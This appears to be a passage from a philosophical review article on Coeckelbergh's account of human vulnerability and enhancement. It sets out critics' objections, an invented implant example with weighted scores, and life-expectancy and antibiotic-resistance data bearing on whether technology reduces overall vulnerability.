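Lemmens thinks the book is more profound than almost anything else on enhancement. But he points out that Coeckelbergh bases the limits of redesign on "something that is common to what it is to be human" and never says what this is. Coeckelbergh also suggests that becoming posthuman would mean "a fissure in the history of vulnerability", without explaining how we would recognise one.

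Lemmens mentions in passing the obvious reply that the common element is vulnerability. This fits the book well, but it doesn't distinguish human beings, since dogs are vulnerable too. If Coeckelbergh adds that humans know they are vulnerable, that excludes dogs, but by his own argument posthumans with minds like ours would know it as well. He could accept this and say that he never needed a border between humans and posthumans, since we can ask which vulnerabilities we want for either. But the common element would then do less than he wanted, because it would rule out an invulnerable descendant and hardly anything else.

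Lemmens's other objection is that the book never mentions the later Heidegger's account of the danger of technology, a surprising omission to Lemmens given how indebted the book is to *Being and Time*. In "The Question Concerning Technology", from the 1950s, Heidegger argued that the real danger of modern technology lies in a way of seeing, rather than in machines such as the atom bomb. He called this way of seeing *Gestell*, or "enframing". Someone who sees this way sees everything as a stock of material and energy available for use, and the Rhine as a supply of water power. The danger is that people will lose the ability to see a river, or each other, in any other way.

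Lemmens agrees with Heidegger only in part. Following the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, he argues that concrete technologies can close off the openness Heidegger wanted to protect, because they helped to create it. Stiegler calls technology a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison. Lemmens is especially worried about automation and about digital networks to which our thinking adapts. If a phone suggested every next step in a woman's day, she might gradually stop asking what sort of life she wanted. That would be a serious problem for Coeckelbergh, because his whole method is to ask this question.

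The book contains some material for a reply. In its example of a hospital that runs like an assembly line, patients are treated almost as a stock of material, as the river is in Heidegger's example. Coeckelbergh could also describe the loss of the questioning attitude as a particularly bad vulnerability transformation. Lemmens might answer that this loss differs from the other transformations, because someone who had lost the attitude could no longer examine them. But people who still have it can foresee the loss and try to prevent it, which seems a good use for the imagination that Coeckelbergh recommends.

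### Later uses of the idea

Coeckelbergh has continued to use the book's vocabulary. In *Vulnerability to Natural Hazards* (2016), he applies "vulnerability transformations" to disasters and asks how natural they are, given how much people intervene in them. In *The art of living with ICTs*, he extends the book's chapter on skill to information and communication technologies and suggests looking for "perhaps less modern" styles of coping.

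The latter essay drew two replies in the journal *Foundations of Science*, which printed the exchange in 2017. Gunkel (2015), in *Better Living Through Technology*, compares the essay to the later Heidegger, because Coeckelbergh now writes that technology "shapes how we see reality". Coeckelbergh basically agrees, which partly answers Lemmens's complaint. Gunkel also applies the essay to Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings that artificial intelligence could threaten human existence. He thinks that asking whether AI will kill us all distracts from how it is already changing our lives. But the two questions don't compete, and extinction is as clear a case of vulnerability as any. Coeckelbergh himself had included a hostile superintelligence in his list of dangers in 2011.

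Gunkel proposes that we should live with technology as hackers do, using it in ways its designers never intended. Coeckelbergh likes the metaphor but thinks such changes are only partly up to us. His example is a drone built for surveillance and killing at a distance. An operator who follows a target on camera may come to see him as a person, although nobody planned this.

The other critic, Hub Zwart, reads Coeckelbergh through Hegel's story of a master who comes to depend on his slave, because the slave does the work and acquires the skills. In Zwart's version, we use machines as slaves and come to depend on them. Coeckelbergh finds this reading attractive, and adds that ordinary users also come to depend on the programmers who understand the machines. But he objects that Hegel's master and slave start out as separate individuals, whereas human beings have never existed without technology.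 He also fears that the story leaves people no room to shape their own vulnerabilities.

Coeckelbergh welcomed Zwart's reading as a help in thinking about the politics of being-at-risk. Power appears in the title of his later chapter, "Vulnerability, AI, and Power in a Global Context" (2022), and the subtitle describes a move from being-at-risk to biopolitics in the COVID-19 pandemic. Biopolitics, a term associated with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, refers to how governments manage the life and health of whole populations.

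## Whether technology can make people less vulnerable overall

A man with an irregular heartbeat has good reason to want a pacemaker even if his vulnerability can never fall to zero. He would have no such reason if his total vulnerability could never fall at all, because the pacemaker would then add at least as much vulnerability as it removed. If nobody can measure that total neutrally, he has to decide how much he minds the risk of a flat battery compared with the risk of a stopped heart.

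Coeckelbergh moves between these three claims. In the 2011 paper, he rules out an overall reduction of vulnerability, and in parts of the book he goes further. Blackford quotes a passage that describes our vulnerability as "merely modified, transformed – if not increased". Lemmens quotes another, in which technologies "at the same time reduce and increase our vulnerability", and takes Coeckelbergh to mean that our efforts make our vulnerabilities grow. But the line Lemmens quotes can also be read as saying only that a technology reduces some vulnerabilities and increases others, which leaves open whether we become more or less vulnerable overall.

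### Blackford's objection

Blackford, who edited the journal that published the 2011 paper, notes that people ordinarily cure diseases, make roads and factories safer and look for alternatives to war. If none of this lowered our overall vulnerability, he argues, we would be deluded to bother, and he finds that conclusion too absurd to accept easily.

Blackford still thinks Coeckelbergh has an impressive case, partly because our desires change along with our powers. People who gain control over something can be disappointed when the control fails. New technologies also create new kinds of competition, and so new ways to lose and feel ashamed. He adds that even aristocrats once put up with sanitation that would appal us, though it may not have made them anxious.

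This argument works for disgust but not for disease, because getting used to a danger changes how much people fear it but does little to stop it from killing them. Henry V of England may not have minded the smell of a medieval camp, but he probably died of dysentery at 35.

Blackford mainly objects to the suggestion that vulnerability increases. He asks why people who can find that they have become more vulnerable by their own standards couldn't sometimes find that they have become less vulnerable by the same standards. This objection isn't conclusive, because some quantities, such as a person's age or the entropy of an isolated system, only go up. Coeckelbergh could reply that vulnerability is like entropy. But physicists have a well-tested law that explains why entropy doesn't fall, while he offers only examples of technologies with side effects.

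Blackford advises Coeckelbergh to keep to his more usual view that we can't measure net gains or losses uncontroversially. Two reasonable people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether an innovation has made us less vulnerable, because they weigh harms differently or differ in how much they dislike risk, and no neutral observer could settle their disagreement.

This is good advice, but it also applies to Coeckelbergh's own claim that the total never falls. That claim compares totals, so if no neutral comparison is possible, he can't assert it as a neutral fact, any more than a transhumanist can assert the opposite.

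### An invented example

Suppose doctors can implant a device that detects infections and releases drugs. The scores below are invented and represent how much harm people can expect from each source.

| | Before | First implant | Improved implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Device failure | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Dependence | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 32 | 18 | 7 |
| Total with dependence counted five times | 40 | 58 | 15 |

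The first implant cuts total vulnerability from 32 to 18 for someone who weights every kind equally. For someone who hates relying on machines and gives dependence five times the weight, it raises the total from 40 to 58. If *w* is the weight on dependence, the total is 30 + 2*w* before the implant and 8 + 10*w* after it, so the totals are equal when *w* is 2.75. The two people therefore disagree about whether a point of dependence is more than 2.75 times as bad as a point of infection, and arithmetic can't settle that.

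The improved implant, by contrast, reduces infection and makes nothing else worse, so total vulnerability falls whatever positive weights are given to the different vulnerabilities. If total vulnerability can never fall, then no technology can reduce one vulnerability without making another worse.

Coeckelbergh would probably say that no implant scores 0 for device failure, because every device can fail. Suppose the improved implant scores 0.001. The total vulnerability score still falls unless someone weights device failure more than 25,000 times as heavily as infection.

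Coeckelbergh could also object to adding the scores at all, since he thinks our vulnerabilities are connected like species in a forest. For example, a patient whose implant has fought off every infection for twenty years may have little immunity left when it breaks. That is a reason to include the effects of a breakdown in the implant's score, but not to expect such connections always to cancel the gain.

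### Evidence from health

According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, global life expectancy reached 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from death rates at each age, whatever the cause, so the figure already includes deaths from cars and resistant bacteria. It wouldn't have risen if new dangers had killed as many people, at the same ages, as new protections saved.

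Longer lives also give people more time to be ill. The World Health Organization estimates that life expectancy rose by 6.3 years between 2000 and 2019, while healthy life expectancy, which counts a year of illness as less than a full year, rose by 5.4. Most of the extra time was healthy. How much a year of illness counts depends on how bad people judge the illness to be, so the healthy life expectancy figure partly reflects value judgments. Life expectancy then fell by 1.7 years between 2019 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which air travel had helped to spread.

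Blackford treats life expectancy as the hard case for his view, and says an observer with other values might still dispute what it implies about overall vulnerability. She might think loneliness matters more than an early death, though she couldn't deny that people have become less likely to die young. We need values to add up different kinds of harm, but we need them much less to compare one kind at two dates.

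Death rates reflect only dangers that have already killed people, so a world full of unused nuclear weapons looks as safe as a world without them. Counting the risks that death rates miss could help Coeckelbergh's case a great deal. By a rough calculation, an extra risk of human extinction of about three in a thousand each year would cancel the whole gain in life expectancy since 1995. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, mostly from technology. That is a little under two in a thousand a year, which would cancel more than half of the gain if every such catastrophe killed everyone. The catastrophes on Coeckelbergh's 2011 list therefore support him much better than his claim about new diseases does, although nobody knows how likely they are.

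Antibiotic resistance, his favourite example of a protection that creates a threat, supports his argument less. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if the drugs had worked. The figure for 1990 was 1.06 million, but the world's population grew by about half over that period, so the rate fell from roughly 20 to 14 per 100,000 people. Deaths among children under five more than halved, while deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80 per cent. The researchers expect 1.91 million deaths from resistance in 2050.

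These numbers are terrible, but they compare antibiotics as they are with antibiotics that always work. A patient whose infection resists every drug is usually about as badly off as patients were before antibiotics. Some people are worse off, such as a man who has a hip replaced because surgeons can normally prevent infection, and then catches a resistant strain. To show that antibiotics haven't reduced vulnerability, Coeckelbergh would need to weigh these losses against all the people the drugs have saved.

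The eradication of smallpox is the closest example to the improved implant. The disease killed around two million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Even so, people became exposed in new ways. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, caught the virus and died. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still keep samples. A release could be devastating because most people born since 1980 have never had the vaccine, which also protected against the related disease mpox.

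Coeckelbergh would be right to say that this transformed vulnerability, but it also reduced it enormously. Someone could reasonably worry about the samples. To prefer the world of 1967, though, she would have to think a release very likely or give very little weight to two million deaths a year.

### Hauskeller's defence of vulnerability

In *Ephemeroi*, Hauskeller (2019), a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, questions the assumption made so far that less vulnerability is better. The title comes from a Greek word for human beings as creatures who live only for a day.

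Hauskeller thinks that only a being whose existence matters to it can be vulnerable. A rock can break, but nobody can harm it, and immortal gods have nothing to lose. Most of the time we know only in the abstract that we will die. In Tolstoy's story, the dying Ivan Ilych finds out what it means that *he* will die, and suffers all the more because his family carries on as usual. Hauskeller imagines that transhumanists, like Ivan, react to mortality as a moral outrage. He considers the fight against vulnerability central to their movement and believes that they would ideally like to end vulnerability for good.

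Hauskeller recommends what his former teacher Gernot Böhme called *Souveränität*, which he translates as "poise". Someone with poise accepts that she and others can be hurt, and enjoys life anyway. He asks what kind of adventure life would be if nothing could be lost. He also accuses transhumanists of being the real conservatives, since they want the young to stay young and the living to stay alive.

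Much of this concerns the temperament of transhumanists, but people can be anxious about something that really is bad. The charge of conservatism is a joke that proves too much, because it would also apply to anyone who doesn't want a broken leg. The point about adventure is more serious, but it supports keeping some risk, not necessarily as much as we have now. Climbers who enjoy danger still use ropes, and few would want weaker ones.

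Hauskeller's most affecting example even counts against his argument. He cites George Orwell's account of a French public hospital in 1929, where patients died alone and others gathered to watch a man suffer under a burning mustard poultice. The account does show, as Hauskeller intends, how much worse suffering is among people who don't care, but those patients also needed effective medicine.

### A transhumanism that accepts vulnerability

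The philosophers Belén Liedo and Jon Rueda replied to Hauskeller in the same journal with *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (2021). They separate ontological vulnerability, which everyone has because everyone can suffer and die, from social vulnerability, which depends on a person's circumstances. A rich man and a homeless man are both mortal, but a cold night is much more dangerous for the homeless man. Liedo and Rueda think Hauskeller describes ontological vulnerability well but overlooks social vulnerability, which we can reduce.

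They also treat vulnerability as a matter of degree, even in its universal form. They agree with Coeckelbergh's 2011 paper that no posthuman could be invulnerable, and they use his account of the many sources of vulnerability. But they conclude that posthumans would be less vulnerable than humans "all things considered", which he denies.

Liedo and Rueda's conclusion needs more support than they give it. A property can come in degrees without having a single scale. Health comes in degrees, for example, but it may be impossible to say whether a woman with asthma is healthier than one with a bad back. Liedo and Rueda themselves expect that enhancement could create new social vulnerabilities, for example if a genetically enhanced class dominated everyone else. They call this a solvable problem, but until someone solves it, those vulnerabilities count toward the total. A stronger body may well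 make a posthuman less vulnerable overall, but it may not do the same for the ordinary people who live beside her.

They defend a weak version of transhumanism instead of the radical one that Hauskeller attacks. They drop the hurry to create a new species, the preference for high technology over simpler remedies and the promise of utopia, but keep the aim of reducing harm, using biological enhancement or social measures, whichever works best. They also argue that our descendants *should* keep some vulnerabilities, because looking after children or sick friends is among the most valuable things people do. They add that severe illness is a misfortune and confers no special goodness.

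It is debatable whether weak transhumanism is still transhumanism. In *Differentiating Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025) distinguish enhancement from transhumanism by its aims. On their account, advocates of enhancement want particular improvements for the good they do, whereas transhumanists want the "complete package" and regard each improvement as a step beyond the human species. Weak transhumanism looks like mere enhancement by this test, since it treats a new species as a possible result rather than the goal. If so, Liedo and Rueda have moved to a neighbouring position rather than reconciled transhumanism with vulnerability. Coeckelbergh still needs to answer that position most, because its supporters never wanted to be invulnerable.

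A more recent argument for preserving human fragility has the same difficulty with the more modest aims of enhancement. In *Ética de la vulnerabilidad y límites normativos del mejoramiento biomédico*, Aguirre-Lanegra (2026) says that advocates of enhancement confuse vulnerability, fragility and weakness. Vulnerability is our openness to being affected, fragility belongs to things whose value is tied to our being able to lose them, and weakness is a deficit that we can correct. He argues that abolishing fragility would also abolish prudence and solidarity, because a being that nothing could hurt would not understand suffering or compassion. That may be true, but people who lived to 150 could still be hurt, for example by losing their friends.

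Aguirre-Lanegra also uses a term from bioethics, "pathogenic" vulnerability, for harm that comes from measures meant to protect people. The term fits many of Coeckelbergh's examples. Aguirre-Lanegra claims only that some enhancements could cause such harm, which is easier to defend than the claim that they all do.

A total can also hide who bears the risk. Monfort and Aguilera (2026), in *Cuerpos vulnerables*, criticize feminist theorists who base ethics on a vulnerability that all humans share, which they contrast with unequal exposure to material conditions. The same criticism applies to claims that "human vulnerability" is rising or falling. If a factory makes cheap medicines for a whole country but poisons one village, the country's total vulnerability may fall, but the villagers still have a grievance that can't be seen in the total.

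### How to choose without a common measure

Olson, a transhumanist writer, objects that the book supplies no standard for weighing one vulnerability against another, and he offers two candidates. One is the philosopher David Pearce's proposal that we use technology to end suffering in all sentient life. The other is Extropianism, Max More's early version of transhumanism, whose values are intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth.

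Pearce's proposal would supply weights, since each harm would count for as much suffering as it causes. But it gives no weight to harms that cause no suffering. A woman who dies in her sleep, with nobody to mourn her, may have lost decades of life without anyone suffering. And if a widow took a drug for grief and stopped missing her husband, the proposal wouldn't count that against the drug. Reducing suffering is surely one thing to consider, but making it the only standard assumes an answer to the question Coeckelbergh wants people to debate. More's list contains eight values but no weights, so it doesn't help someone who must choose between vitality and opportunity.

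Coeckelbergh's own answer is that the public should discuss which changes we want. In a line Van Den Eede quotes, he says we "should explore as far as we can, with science and imagination" what our interventions would do. This is a procedure, but Olson asked for a standard. People who discuss the first implant still need reasons for how they weigh dependence, and a majority can choose badly.

Communities can still decide without a common measure, and often have to. A town council that can afford either a library or a safer road has no neutral way to compare the benefits of reading with the prevention of injuries, but it can find out how many accidents the road would prevent and hear from the people who live beside it. Discussion can also rule out options that are worse by everyone's standards and show people how much their priorities differ. Blackford also favours such conversations, but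 warns that the word "we" can mislead here, since the participants may not have enough in common.

The discussion becomes harder if technology changes people's values, as Coeckelbergh believes it does. Suppose people give dependence a weight of five before they have the first implant, and a weight of one after ten years with it. They would reject the implant beforehand and approve of it afterwards, as the widow might with her drug. They would approve of the improved implant at both times, so their earlier and later judgments conflict only when the result depends on the weights that changed.

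The discussion may also begin too late, as Van Den Eede fears. He finds that most of our everyday behaviour is guided by a third attitude, between supporting enhancement and opposing it, in which we don't notice the issue. For example, hundreds of millions of people carried smartphones before anybody knew how the devices would affect their attention or their friendships.

Some technologies, however, need regulatory approval before they can be used, and Van Den Eede's doubt is weaker for these. Aguirre-Lanegra cites the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a European treaty that forbids interventions intended to change the genome of a person's descendants. The first children known to have edited genomes were born in 2018, 21 years after the signatories had debated the practice. He also cites a 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution, passed when few people had brain implants, that protects brain activity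 and the data drawn from it.

Aguirre-Lanegra's proposal would make such debates easier to start. He wants ordinary medical supervision for reversible changes that affect only one person, stricter conditions for changes to abilities central to someone's identity, and a moratorium on changes whose effects are very uncertain and hard to reverse. He would prohibit enhancements that are irreversible and heritable. He relies on a sharp distinction between therapy and enhancement, which Coeckelbergh rejects, but one could keep the graded rules without it. Anyone who suspects that a change will alter the values by which they judge it would be sensible to ask whether it can be undone.
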